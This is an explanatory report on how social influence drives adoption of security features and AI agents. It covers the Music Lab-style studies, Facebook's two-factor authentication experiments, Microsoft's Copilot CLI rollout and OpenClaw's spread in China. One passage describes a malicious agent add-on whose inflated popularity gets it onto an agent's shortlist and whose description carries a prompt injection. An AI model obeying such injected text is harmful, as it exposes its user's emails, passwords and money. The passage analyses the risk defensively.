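People who followed the crowd in Music Lab lost only a few minutes to a mediocre song. In *Can social influence be exploited to compromise security*, Sarkar, Shakarian and colleagues (2019) asked whether other people's choices could lead someone to a worse security product even after they had a chance to learn which was best. Each of 357 players acted as a bank's security officer and chose one of six cyber-defence providers in each of 18 rounds. The best provider stopped seven attacks a round and the other five stopped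 six each. Players weren't told this, but after every round they learned how many attacks their provider had stopped and earned two cents for each.

For the first 12 rounds they played alone. After that they could see the choices of six peers at other banks, who were in fact computer programs. For each player, the researchers picked one of the five worse providers at random and had the peers promote it in one of several patterns. The last round ended as follows:

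| What the peers did | Players choosing the promoted provider | Players choosing any provider except the best |
|---|---|---|
| No promotion | 8.8% | 45.6% |
| One peer chose it throughout | 18.1% | 30.6% |
| One more peer chose it each round | 20.3% | 48.1% |
| Most peers chose it early | 19.2% | 43.8% |
| Most peers chose it late | 22.5% | 49.4% |

Sarkar and colleagues concluded that social influence can be a powerful way to push people towards worse security. The middle column supports this, since promotion roughly doubled the promoted provider's share, but the right-hand column does not. Nearly half the players who saw no promotion were on a worse provider anyway, and heavy promotion hardly changed that proportion. The peers seem mostly to have moved players from one worse provider to another. With only 55 to 81 players in each group, differences of a few points could also be due to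 chance.

The total scores are inconclusive because they partly reflect who stayed in the game. The groups stopped an average of 104 to 106 attacks, but anyone who played all 18 rounds would have stopped at least 108, even with the worst choices. A companion paper, *Use of a controlled experiment and computational models to measure the impact* (2019), reports that some players left before the end.

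Moving people from one bad option to another can still be dangerous. In the game, the five worse providers were equally good, so it made no difference which of them a player chose. Among agent add-ons, one of the worse options may steal passwords, and its author gains from every extra user, whether that user would otherwise have chosen the safest add-on or one that was merely clumsy.

The timing of promotion mattered too. When four of the six peers chose the promoted provider as soon as players could see them, 30% of players followed in that round, but the share fell to 19% by the last round. Many players left after trying the provider and seeing the result. Someone who chooses a bad AI agent gets no such score at the end of the month.

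### Using the crowd to promote a safeguard

If popularity signals can increase demand for a song, they might also increase the use of security features. In *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014) tested this on 50,000 Facebook users. Each user saw one of eight announcements promoting three optional security features. Login Notifications warned users of new logins, Login Approvals asked for a code as well as a password, and Trusted Contacts let chosen friends vouch for someone who was locked out. Seven announcements mentioned friends' use of the features in different ways, and the eighth did not mention other people.

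The most effective version simply gave the number of the user's friends who used security features. It led 37% more viewers to explore the features than the announcement without social information. However, people who explored the features adopted them at the same rate whichever kind of announcement they had seen.

The social announcements produced more adopters only by bringing more people to the page. Suppose that 100 viewers of the ordinary announcement explore a feature and 30 switch it on. With the friends' count, 37% more people explore it, so 137 do, and about 41 switch it on. (Only the 37% is a real figure.) The extra visitors might have been idle onlookers who rarely went further, but they adopted at about the same rate as the others. Still, knowing that friends used the feature apparently didn't make people who were already looking at it more willing to adopt it. *The Security &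 Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) describes three barriers to using protections: awareness, motivation and ability. In these terms, social proof helped with awareness.

The results may be worse without such an announcement. Das also studied how 1.5 million Facebook users took up three security features as their friends did. The study was observational, so nobody controlled which users had friends who adopted the features. In *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*, he reports that for the vast majority of people, having some friends who used two-factor authentication (a password plus a code) was associated with being less likely to use it themselves. The relationship became positive only when many of their friends used it.

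Homophily can't easily explain a negative relationship, because cautious people tend to have cautious friends, which would normally produce a positive one. Das suspects stigma. The first people to use a security feature are often unusually worried about security, and others may decide that it's meant for people like that. He cites a workplace study in which employees regarded colleagues as paranoid if they encrypted emails about trivial matters such as lunch. He says that no controlled experiment has tested this explanation. A simpler possibility is that the few friends who use two-factor authentication put others off by complaining about typing in codes.

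Das reports in *How Us Shady Geeks Put Others Off Security* that the exception to the negative relationship was Trusted Contacts, a feature that can't work unless the user involves friends. *Social Cybersecurity*, the summary of a talk he gave in 2018, says that a feature's design strongly affects how far it can spread socially, and that qualities such as being observable and inclusive help. In interviews for *The Effect of Social Influence on Security Sensitivity*, Das, Kim and colleagues found that when people changed their behaviour because of someone else, a key reason was being able to see others use a feature.

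This puts an agent's safeguards at a disadvantage, because other people can see the agent in use but rarely see the safeguards. A developer could reduce the disadvantage by displaying how many people use a safeguard, as Facebook did. But a new safeguard has few users, and if Das is right about small numbers, displaying an accurate count could put people off.

It might work better to design the safeguard to involve other people. For instance, an agent could require a second person's approval for payments above a limit, or add a line to each email saying that its user had checked it. Both share the features that set Trusted Contacts apart, but nobody has shown that either would spread.

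### What a better prompt can achieve

Facebook's later experiments tested ways other than social proof to persuade people to use two-factor authentication. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues ran each experiment on an average of about 622,000 American users who didn't have it switched on, and measured how many clicked to turn it on.

The first experiment combined three headlines with three explanations. A headline telling users they could increase their own protection against hacking produced 33% more clicks than a neutral one. Explaining when Facebook would ask for a code produced 28% more. Saying security was the company's responsibility made no detectable difference, and neither did a promise that setup would take only a few minutes. Later experiments added the user's first name (26% more clicks), covered the whole news feed until the user responded (22%) and offered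 a greyed-out "Not Now" button beside a bright "Turn On" (11%).

These large percentage gains start from a small base, since the researchers' statistical model implies that only about 1% of people who saw the neutral message clicked. If all five gains multiplied together, which the team did not test, the figure would be about 3%. In the Bass example, even 2% a week left most of the market unprotected, and a platform can't repeat the same prompt every week without people learning to ignore it. Fewer than 10% of Google's users had two-factor authentication in 2018, about seven years after large services began offering it.

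Of the people who did switch the feature on, 95.2% still had it enabled after 90 days, about 8% more than among users who had turned it on without a prompt. By contrast, most members of Centola's forum never returned. A setting stays on unless someone turns it off, so installation is an unusually good time to put an agent's protections in place.

### Language models that follow the crowd

An agent makes some of the choices that affect its own security. For example, it may search a catalogue for an add-on that can read spreadsheets and install one that its user has never heard of. Hashemi and colleagues tested how language models respond to popularity counts. They gave 13 models a version of Music Lab with 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics.

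In each run, one copy of a model received the tastes of an invented listener. It chose four songs by title, then received their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next run. Each model had one world without counts, eight that displayed them and eight that also sorted the songs by them. There were 168,480 runs in total.

Most models herded more than people had. The researchers measured how far each world's recommendations departed from those the same model made without seeing counts, using a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, which is zero when they match. With counts displayed, the average distance was about nine times the figure for Music Lab's human visitors, and with sorting it was about four times. The first 30 copies in a world of 720 were usually a better guide to the final ranking than the songs'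 own appeal. People's choices had moved back towards quality in the second half of the experiment, but the models' didn't reliably do so.

The more capable models herded less. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced slightly more predictable outcomes than people did when the list was sorted. Stronger models have come out since then, so the agents people now use may be less easily led, at least in a task this simple. Songs also have no hidden defects for a careful model to find. The comparison with humans is rough, because the models read lyrics and recommended songs, while people heard the music and downloaded it.

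The choice from titles is the worrying part for add-ons, because inflated popularity counts could get a malicious add-on onto an agent's shortlist. That may be enough to do harm, since the agent then reads the add-on's description, which a stranger wrote and which can contain a prompt injection. The software around the model controls what the model sees, so a developer can easily remove popularity counts from the catalogue and shuffle its order, a countermeasure with no equivalent for people. Letting the models examine 12 songs instead of four also reduced herding but didn't eliminate it. Agents' installs raise the download counts that people see, which makes those counts even weaker evidence that a person has checked the add-on.

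### From songs to an agent with access to a mailbox

None of these experiments involved installing a program that could empty someone's bank account. People might be more careful when the stakes are high, in which case results about free songs would exaggerate the role of popularity. They might also rely more on other people's choices, because the decision is harder. How soon people can discover a mistake probably matters most.

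| Choice | Cost of choosing badly | When the person finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a song in Music Lab | A few minutes | Before downloading it |
| Joining the forum in Centola's experiment | A few minutes | On the first visit |
| Choosing a provider in Sarkar and colleagues' game | Two cents a round | After each round |
| Installing an agent that turns out not to be useful | A few hours | Within days |
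| Installing an agent that turns out not to be secure | Emails, passwords or money | Possibly never |

In every experiment where people recovered from a misleading signal, they could judge the options for themselves. Music Lab's visitors heard the songs, readers of the news site read the comments, and players of the security game saw how many attacks their provider had stopped. Users can judge an agent's usefulness in the same way, so the findings probably apply to that judgment. People would try an agent because it was popular, then stop using it if it disappointed them. But they can't judge its security this way, so no similar correction would happen if many of them adopted an insecure agent.

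People will be cautious about high stakes only if they notice them. Installing an agent is free and takes less than an hour with someone else's help, so it can feel more like downloading a song than like giving a stranger the keys to an office. If so, the low-stakes experiments are a better guide to agent adoption than the real consequences would suggest. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by describing the same agent's permissions vaguely to some people and concretely to others, then checking whether a high download count sways the first group more.

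A store for agent add-ons could run a more direct experiment by copying Music Lab's design. It would assign each visitor to one of several versions of the store, some showing download counts and some not, and count downloads separately for each version. The store could then measure whether showing the counts leads people to install more add-ons or just different ones, whether they grant wider permissions to popular add-ons, and how many of the add-ons they install turn out to be malicious.

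## Workplace records and surveys on who takes up AI agents

Companies that give their staff an AI agent can log who opened it and when. Unlike the experiments with songs and health forums, these logs record people taking up actual agents. But colleagues do not end up together at random, so it is harder to tell why people who work together adopt together.

### Microsoft's rollout of a command-line agent

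Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft. Their analysis of adoption covers Copilot CLI, an agent from Microsoft-owned GitHub that works from the command line, running commands to carry out programming tasks. The engineers had been able to use an older Copilot in their code editors for several years, so they were deciding whether to add an agent to the AI help they already had. The researchers excluded engineers with access to Claude Code, Anthropic's rival agent, because those engineers faced a different choice.

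The study covers 5 January to 29 April 2026. Each engineer has one record per week until the week they first open Copilot CLI, and then drops out of the data. Someone who first opens it in week five contributes four weeks marked "no" and one marked "yes". The model estimates the chance that an engineer who has never used the tool will try it in a given week:

log-odds of first use = week + division + engineer's own characteristics + coworkers' use

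The last term contains three measures, each covering the previous 14 days:

- the share of the engineer's code-review partners who used the tool, counting people with whom the engineer had exchanged at least three reviews before the rollout
- the share of "skip-level" colleagues who used it, meaning everyone who reports up to the same manager's manager
- whether the engineer's direct manager used it

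The other terms are controls. The week term removes the effect of anything that reached the whole company at once, such as GitHub's general release of the tool on 25 February. The division term removes differences between large parts of the company. The remaining controls are the engineer's career stage, years at Microsoft, days spent using the older Copilot, and the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) they had been making each week.

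Looking back 14 days also helps show who influenced whom, because an engineer who has never opened the tool can hardly have passed it on to colleagues who were already using it.

### Who tried it and who kept using it

The researchers counted an engineer as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least five of the 14 days beginning with their first use. Coworkers' use went with higher odds of both trying the tool and keeping it. For skip-level colleagues and the direct manager, the link with trying was much stronger:

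| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level colleagues used it | None did | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | Manager did not | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of code-review partners used it | None did | +54% | A similar rise |
| Used the older Copilot on more than 60 days | Never used it | +83% | 12% to 15% lower |
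| Made two or more pull requests a week | Made none | +34% | +31% |

These are changes in odds, which are easy to mistake for changes in probability. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 2% of engineers with no skip-level colleagues using the tool try it in a given week, so their odds are 2 to 98, or 0.020. Raising the odds by 216% multiplies them by 3.16, to 0.064, which is a probability of 6.1%. After 16 weeks, 28% of engineers would have tried the tool at the 2% weekly rate, compared with 63% at the 6.1% rate.

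When an event is common, the same kind of figure means less. If half of the adopters with no skip-level colleagues using the tool kept it, their odds would be 1. Raising these by 66% gives 1.66, or a probability of 62%. (The 2% and the half are invented.)

Engineers who had used the older Copilot were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to stay with it, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. Daniel Russo, a software engineering researcher at Aalborg University, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that "Trying is social; staying is about fit".

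That slightly oversimplifies, since engineers whose colleagues used the tool were also more likely to keep using it. Similarly, in Centola's health forum, people who joined after several signals came back more often. But two weeks is a short time to measure whether people keep using a tool, and colleagues' use may have mattered because those colleagues helped with problems.

The first use of a risky agent matters more than the first use of most products because that is usually when people decide which files and accounts the agent can reach. They may make that decision just after watching a colleague use the agent.

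### What the logs cannot separate

Murphy-Hill and colleagues write in their abstract that first use "spread primarily through social networks". They are more careful when discussing limitations, where they say they cannot separate peer influence from homophily. They also can't account for week-to-week changes in an individual engineer's circumstances, such as a new project.

This problem is common, and more data of the same kind may not solve it. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, begin with the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they both like jumping off bridges and became friends for that reason, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Restraining Joey would keep Ian from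 jumping only in the first case.

They then prove that unobserved similarity and influence produce the same patterns in the records. Suppose Priya and Tom both like working on the command line, so both chose a team that builds command-line tools, and as a result they review each other's code. Nobody has recorded this preference. Tom tries the agent in February.

1. Tom's trying it is evidence that he likes the command line.
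2. His working with Priya is evidence that she likes it too.
3. Her liking it makes her more likely to try the agent in March.

Tom's use therefore predicts Priya's even if she never hears about it. Controlling for Priya's earlier behaviour doesn't remove this association, and neither does adding a third colleague. To remove it, researchers would need to observe everything that drives the behaviour or everything that determines who is connected to whom, or make strong assumptions about the form of the relationships.

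Social influence is easier to separate from shared preferences in a workplace than in a network of friends, because engineers rarely choose their manager's manager. A company also has some information about why it put people on the same team. But it hires people for particular kinds of work, so a team that builds command-line tools will include many people who like them.

The results suggest that shared circumstances are also a problem. The strongest association was with the skip-level group, which can include people who seldom work together but share a senior manager. If the tool had spread mainly between coworkers, code-review partners might have been the strongest influence, since they regularly deal with each other's work. If a senior manager tells everyone in the group to try the tool, many will do so within a few weeks without copying one another. The division term doesn't remove this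 effect, because each division contains many such groups.

LeadDev interprets the skip-level result as a sign that engineers were responding to what the wider organisation seemed to value, which can turn enthusiasm into obligation. Another possible explanation is that the two measures overlap, since many code-review partners belong to the same skip-level group. The model has to divide one association between them, so their ranking may be less meaningful than it looks.

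A re-analysis of doctors' adoption of the antibiotic tetracycline found that promotion can also look like contagion. Microsoft held an internal "Agentic Engineering Day" of demonstrations and hands-on sessions, and several attendees said they moved towards Copilot CLI afterwards.

### How large the error can be

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, measured how much similarity between friends can inflate their apparent influence on each other. They followed the spread of Yahoo! Go, a mobile service launched in July 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. Adoption at first appeared highly contagious. After five months, the share of adopters among an adopter's contacts was five times the share among a non-adopter's. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within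 two days of each other as they would be if adoption dates were shuffled.

The researchers then compared each user who had an adopter friend with a user who had none but was equally likely to have one. They estimated this likelihood from 46 characteristics, including age, location, type of phone and the kinds of pages each user read. In the first two-week comparison, users with an adopter friend were nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users without one, but only about three times as likely as their matched counterparts. Over the whole period, influence accounted for at most 49.8% of adoption among users with adopter friends, and the remaining adopters in that group would have adopted anyway.

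The 49.8% credited to influence is an upper bound because the matching could only use recorded characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas point out that in the Yahoo study, any unrecorded similarity that affects both friendship and adoption is still counted as influence.

The simple comparison exaggerated influence most in the early weeks, because early adopters were especially like their adopter friends. It also exaggerated influence most among people with many adopter friends. For those with four or more, its estimate was seven times the matched one. Microsoft's 216% figure combines both conditions, because it comes from the first four months of a rollout and from the engineers with the most users around them.

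Dividing Microsoft's figures by three or seven would still be a mistake, because the model already controls for some differences between engineers. How much those controls help depends on what they measure, as *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) showed with a Facebook experiment. Facebook had randomly hidden some posts in which a friend shared a link. People who saw such a post were 6.8 times as likely to share the link as people from whom Facebook had hidden it. The researchers could then check the estimates they would have made without an experiment against this correct answer.

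With no controls, the estimate of peer influence was 28.5 times, which is 320% too high. Controlling for age and gender left it 231% too high. Adding a count of how often each person had already shared links from the same website reduced the error to 31%, and a model with more than 3,700 measures of past behaviour reduced it to below 10%. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, also found that ignoring people's earlier adoption decisions greatly overstates peer influence.

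Career stage and years at the company are weaker controls, like age and gender. Days of using the older Copilot are closer to the behaviour in question, though an assistant inside an editor is a different sort of tool. The study does not control for how much each engineer already worked from the command line, though doing so might have removed more of the error. Eckles and Bakshy warn that their method works least well for new or rare behaviours, because people have no history with them, and using agents is new for most people.

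In the Facebook experiment, seeing a friend's post made people almost seven times as likely to share the link, partly because they learned from it that the link existed. The most reasonable reading of the Microsoft study is that colleagues probably do influence who tries an agent, but by less than the raw figures suggest, and nobody can determine the size of that influence from the logs.

If a tenth of a senior manager's group starts using an agent, others in the group are likely to follow, whether they copy their colleagues, share their tastes or obey the same instruction. A security team could use those first users as its cue to protect the whole group, without knowing why adoption spreads.

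### How much depends on the employer

Another workplace study found a smaller role for colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts text and summarises emails and meetings. Copilot is an assistant rather than an agent, but the trial shows what happens after an employer provides access.

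Over 90% of the workers who received the tool tried it at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% of workers when they first got access, then settled at about 37% in the last two months. Average use ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Differences between firms explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents.

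The share of a worker's colleagues who also had the assistant explained almost none of the differences in use. On the researchers' larger estimate, going from no licensed colleagues to the typical share of 12% predicted use in an extra 0.65% of weeks. This is weak evidence against peer influence, because each firm could buy only 300 licences and the typical worker had one close colleague with access. The researchers also counted only licences, not whether anyone saw a colleague using the assistant. They don't claim that any of these factors caused the differences in use.

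The differences between firms suggest that employers strongly influence how a tool spreads, through training, managers or the kind of work they do. An employer that can raise use from 6% to 75% of weeks can probably also affect which settings people use, though the trial did not test this.

Castro et al. (2026), in *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations*, have registered a trial that could separate colleagues' influence from other causes of adoption. A commercial bank is introducing an AI tool for assessing credit, and in a randomly chosen half of its branches, one employee will be assigned to help colleagues use it. If use rises faster in those branches, similarity between colleagues can't be the reason, because the branches were chosen at random. However, the trial tests organised help, which goes beyond seeing a colleague use the tool.

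### Use and output, but not safety

Microsoft logged when its engineers used an agent and how much code they produced. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who adopted Copilot CLI or Claude Code had about 24% more pull requests accepted than they otherwise would have, and the gain had not clearly faded after four months. If that is right, many engineers had a good reason to keep using these tools, and hype is a poor explanation for why they did. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, and acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

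The study did not measure security incidents, the permissions engineers granted, or whether engineers checked commands before the agent ran them, so it can't show whether careful habits spread along with the tool. These habits might well spread less, since engineers can see a colleague's finished code but usually not the permissions they gave the agent. A company could examine this with the same weekly model by replacing first use with the first time an engineer lets the agent act without asking.

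Every engineer in the study also had a tool their employer had approved. A colleague's use of Copilot CLI at Microsoft at least showed that the company allowed it, whereas a friend's use of OpenClaw offers no such assurance. The engineers were not typical of the people who queued in Shenzhen, many of whom needed help installing OpenClaw. People who can't judge a tool themselves may rely more on others, so the study may understate social influence among the general public. They may also give up sooner when the tool proves difficult.

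The researchers advise companies to make engineers' use of agents visible to their colleagues. This seems reasonable for an approved tool with good default settings, but it would also speed up the spread of an insecure one.

### What users say about their reasons

Surveys, unlike logs, let researchers ask people why they use AI. For a *Harvard Business Review* article on peer influence, Microsoft researchers asked employees how much their colleagues influenced them. According to PEX Network's *Why leadership matters for AI adoption but trusted colleagues may matter more*, 88% of employees in the top quarter for AI use described their close colleagues as highly influential, compared with 50% in the bottom quarter.

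The gap is large, but the direction of influence is unclear. Enthusiastic colleagues may have turned people into heavy users, or heavy users may seek out colleagues who share their interest and then credit them for it. People are also not very good at identifying what influenced them.

Half of the lightest users also considered their colleagues highly influential, perhaps because those colleagues avoided AI or complained about it. PEX Network describes a similar pattern in a services company's 1,100-person division, where groups of light users were often surrounded by other light users. Colleagues may slow a tool's spread as well as speed it up, although homophily could produce these groups too.

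Fear of falling behind is another motive. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 65% of respondents feared falling behind if they did not use AI to adapt quickly. For the report, a research firm surveyed 20,000 knowledge workers in ten countries between February and April 2026 and screened out anyone who never used AI at work.

The screening makes the figure hard to apply to workers in general. According to a Gallup survey that PEX Network cites, four in ten American employees never use AI. If the same were true in the ten countries, between 39% and 79% of all workers would have feared falling behind, depending on how many non-users shared the fear. The question was also about AI in general, not agents, and workers who fear falling behind may not install anything because of it.

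Where fear of falling behind drives adoption, it works differently from social proof. People who adopt an agent because others' choices suggest it is safe may stop when a researcher publishes a warning, but those who adopt it to keep up with colleagues may already believe the warning and go ahead anyway. An approved and better-protected agent would help this second group more than further information about the risks.

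Microsoft also describes a separate July 2025 survey of 1,800 workers, in which employees whose managers actively modelled AI use reported 30 points higher trust in agents. The survey can't show that the managers' example caused this. If it did, that would be a concern, because watching a manager use an agent reveals almost nothing about how well the agent resists prompt injection.

### What a survey of current users leaves out

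Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average score was 3.90 for intending to continue using it and 3.18, just above neutral, for seeing it as risky.

Intention was much more closely related to perceived benefit than to perceived risk. Its correlation with seeing OpenClaw as better than the alternatives was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match, and its correlation with perceived risk was −0.29. In Du's statistical model, benefits improve people's attitude to the program, and risks and privacy concerns increase their distrust of it. Attitude had about twice the weight of distrust in predicting intention (0.49 against −0.22).

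The survey doesn't show that security worries do little to hold back adoption, because it admitted only people who had already used OpenClaw. Suppose 1,000 people hear about the program and half worry about its risks. If 10% of the worried people and 50% of the others install it, there are 50 worried users and 250 unworried ones. A survey of these 300 users would find only 17% worried, and those users might be almost as keen to continue as the rest, since they had strong enough reasons to install it despite their doubts. Yet worry would have prevented 200 installations.

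People who had tried OpenClaw and given it up could take part, but Du recruited partly through online communities for AI tools, where such people are probably scarce. Participants answered only once, so the survey can't show whether low perceived risk led people to continue or wanting to continue led them to play down the risk. Du also didn't ask about friends, colleagues or popularity, so the survey can't show how many of the 436 participants installed OpenClaw because other people had. Du suggests social influence as a subject for later research.

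## How OpenClaw spread, from first release to installation events

The order in which OpenClaw reached different groups gives some clues to why people installed it. Few people noticed it in its first two months. It then became famous within a week, and a month later it was drawing crowds in China.

### From weekend project to sensation

Peter Steinberger, who had earlier founded a PDF software company, wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It connected WhatsApp to a language model that could run commands on his Mac, and he called it Warelay, from "WhatsApp relay". By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot, a play on Claude, the Anthropic model behind it. Li and colleagues describe the attention it received in those two months as modest.

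*Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the surge in late January to a post on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so Steinberger renamed the program Moltbot on 27 January. He disliked how that sounded and changed it to OpenClaw about three days later. The new name came with a reworked program that could use several companies' models, and with ClawHub, an open marketplace for add-ons. That week, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents instead of people.

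Within 48 hours of the last renaming, OpenClaw was gaining about 710 GitHub stars an hour. Adela (2026), in *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*, reports that OpenClaw's website drew two million visitors in one week. Mac Minis, Apple's small desktop computers, sold out as hobbyists bought them to give their agents a separate machine.

Moltbook probably helped news of OpenClaw travel beyond programmers, because anyone can grasp the idea of bots chatting with each other. In Rogers's terms, it made agents more observable. It was poor evidence of what agents could do, though, since people soon found ways to get onto the site too. Interest in Moltbook and OpenClaw rose together, and either could have driven the other, because Moltbook needed OpenClaw's users to supply its bots. China soon had its own version, a forum on Baidu's message-board site that barred humans from posting. It opened on 13 March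 and had 40,000 followers by the end of the month, according to DoNews' *openclaw*, a Chinese technology site's news feed.

In February, a vague Super Bowl advert for the company AI.com added to the publicity. The company's founder described the product as an easy and secure version of OpenClaw, but Willison (2026) found that visitors could only reserve a username at that point. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the program. A newcomer might have taken the hire as a sign that OpenClaw was sound, although hiring a program's author does nothing to check its security.

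### Queues, installers and grants in China

Chinese companies were already building on OpenClaw in February, when Youdao, a subsidiary of the internet company NetEase, released a desktop agent called LobsterAI. The public events followed in March. Zhong Yucheng, the Tencent director who helped organise the Shenzhen event, described how it came about in Cheng's interview.

1. On 1 March, Tencent's cloud division offered its own staff several hundred free trial vouchers for OpenClaw. Staff claimed them all in under 20 seconds.
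2. Many then asked how to install the program, so Zhong's team planned a help session for staff on Friday 6 March.
3. Others suggested opening it to the public. Two days before the event, the team posted a teaser video on WeChat, China's main messaging app, and it went viral.
4. The team doubled its ten volunteers to twenty. On the day people started queuing at 9 a.m., and it brought in nearly ten more.

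*China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products* (Sun, 2026) describes people holding numbered tickets and hundreds of reservation slots filling by 11 a.m. Most reports put the queue at nearly 1,000 people, but The Asset, a financial publication, reported hundreds, based on social media posts. Zhong estimates that 80% of attendees had no technical background. Attendees included a retired engineer in his sixties, a mother pushing a stroller and some primary school pupils.

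The volunteers completed more than 500 installations, so up to half the people in the queue left without one if the higher estimate of its size is right. At 25 minutes each, 500 installations take about 208 hours, or seven hours for each of 30 volunteers. An event like this can't reach many people directly, so its main effect, if it had one, must have come from the video beforehand and the footage afterwards.

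On 11 March people queued for the same service at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing. That day, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned state bodies against installing OpenClaw on work computers. Other technology companies held meetups in early March to help students and business customers set up OpenClaw, according to Global Voices.

Zhong says his team wasn't thinking of marketing when it planned the Shenzhen event. Tencent's own agents, WorkBuddy and QClaw, had not yet formally launched. But Ding Ning, who heads Tencent's AI products for developers, said in the same interview that the attention led the company to release WorkBuddy before its planned mid-March date. Companies that sell cloud servers and access to language models also gain when people run agents, even if the agent is free.

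The new products made installation much easier. QClaw, for example, installed in one click and took instructions through WeChat. People who wanted the original program could pay for help. According to Xiong's *Raising Claws*, freelancers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, charged 100 to 200 yuan (about $14 to $29) to install OpenClaw remotely, less than half the price of a home visit.

Local governments offered much larger sums. Shenzhen's Longgang district advertised grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder, and Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan ($730,000) for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry, as Gordon reports. These grants rewarded people for building businesses, not for installing the program. They may have drawn in would-be founders and reassured others that officials approved,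 but they gave the retired engineer no reason to queue.

### What people said they wanted

According to Zhong, most of the people who came to Tencent without technical training were simply curious about AI. Jan Wuppermann of the IT company NTT Data told Gordon that he often hears this attitude from Chinese friends: "It's there anyway, I may as well use it." Others wanted an agent to do their work. *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) about the end of the craze, describes this as the most attractive promise and reports that "Have you raised your lobster today?" became a catchphrase in technology circles.

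When some people online mocked the retired engineer and the mother for wasting their time on something they didn't understand, Zhong, an organiser, replied that simply trying the program already put them "ahead of most people". That argument appeals to people who fear being left behind, a common worry in Microsoft's survey of AI users, however useful the program is to them. But Zhong had an event to defend, Wuppermann was passing on what friends had told him, and neither had surveyed the people who installed OpenClaw.

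### After the crowds

QClaw shows how quickly a product can gain users without retaining them. It gained more than a million users in its first week of testing in March, according to DoNews' *QClaw*, while 凤凰网 puts the figure at several million. In July Tencent moved QClaw's staff to the unit that runs WorkBuddy. TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) reports that the service stopped accepting new users on 24 September.

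Many users had lost interest by then, and 凤凰网 describes copies sitting unopened on people's computers. Tasks failed when a web page or document changed its format, and some people spent longer adjusting the agent than the work would have taken by hand. OpenClaw's score on WeChat's index of attention to topics peaked in March and then kept falling.

Tencent also had a commercial reason to close QClaw. Most people used it for free and were hard to persuade to pay, whereas WorkBuddy sold to businesses. NetEase evidently still saw some value in QClaw's users. ChinaTechNews' *NetEase Capitalizes on Tencent AI Shutdown as Chinese Desktop Agent Competition Intensifies* (2026) reports that NetEase built a tool to move them to LobsterAI.

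Outside China, use held up better. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programs to many companies' language models, publishes the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each program processes. In spring 2026, OpenClaw was first in OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* with 13.7 trillion tokens, and its weekly use had just risen by 71%. By late autumn, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page listed 10.5 trillion tokens and a daily rank of ninth. Both totals appear to cover a month. If so, use had fallen by 23%.

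The OpenRouter total measures work done rather than the number of users, so an agent that runs all night can outweigh a hundred light users. It also leaves out anyone who connects OpenClaw directly to a model company or runs a model at home. Anthropic announced that from 4 April its Claude subscriptions would no longer cover use through OpenClaw, so some subscribers may have moved to OpenRouter. That would raise the later total even if overall use had not grown.

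The developers kept trying to make the program easier to start. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, began as an effort to simplify installation, according to OpenClaw's announcement. New users could now connect an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription and finish the settings by talking to the agent.

### What the adoption figures count

GitHub stars are the best-dated record of OpenClaw's growth. The totals up to April come from Li and colleagues, and the August one from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Dividing the differences by the number of days gives the pace:

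| Period in 2026 | Stars at the end | New stars per day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January to 2 February | about 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 to 12 February | 190,000 | 13,000 |
| 12 to 24 February | 224,000 | 2,800 |
| 24 February to 3 March | 250,829 | 3,800 |
| 3 to 24 March | 335,000 | 4,000 |
| 24 March to 25 April | 360,000 | 800 |
| 25 April to 26 August | 388,000 | 230 |

The earliest figures for OpenClaw's GitHub stars are rough. Li and colleagues also write that it reached 100,000 stars in 12 days, which is hard to reconcile with 190,000 after 14. The figures are more reliable from mid-February, since Willison counted 196,000 on 15 February and Adela gives 199,000 for the same month. The comparison with Linux, which supposedly took 30 years to collect 100,000 stars, can't be right because GitHub only opened in 2008.

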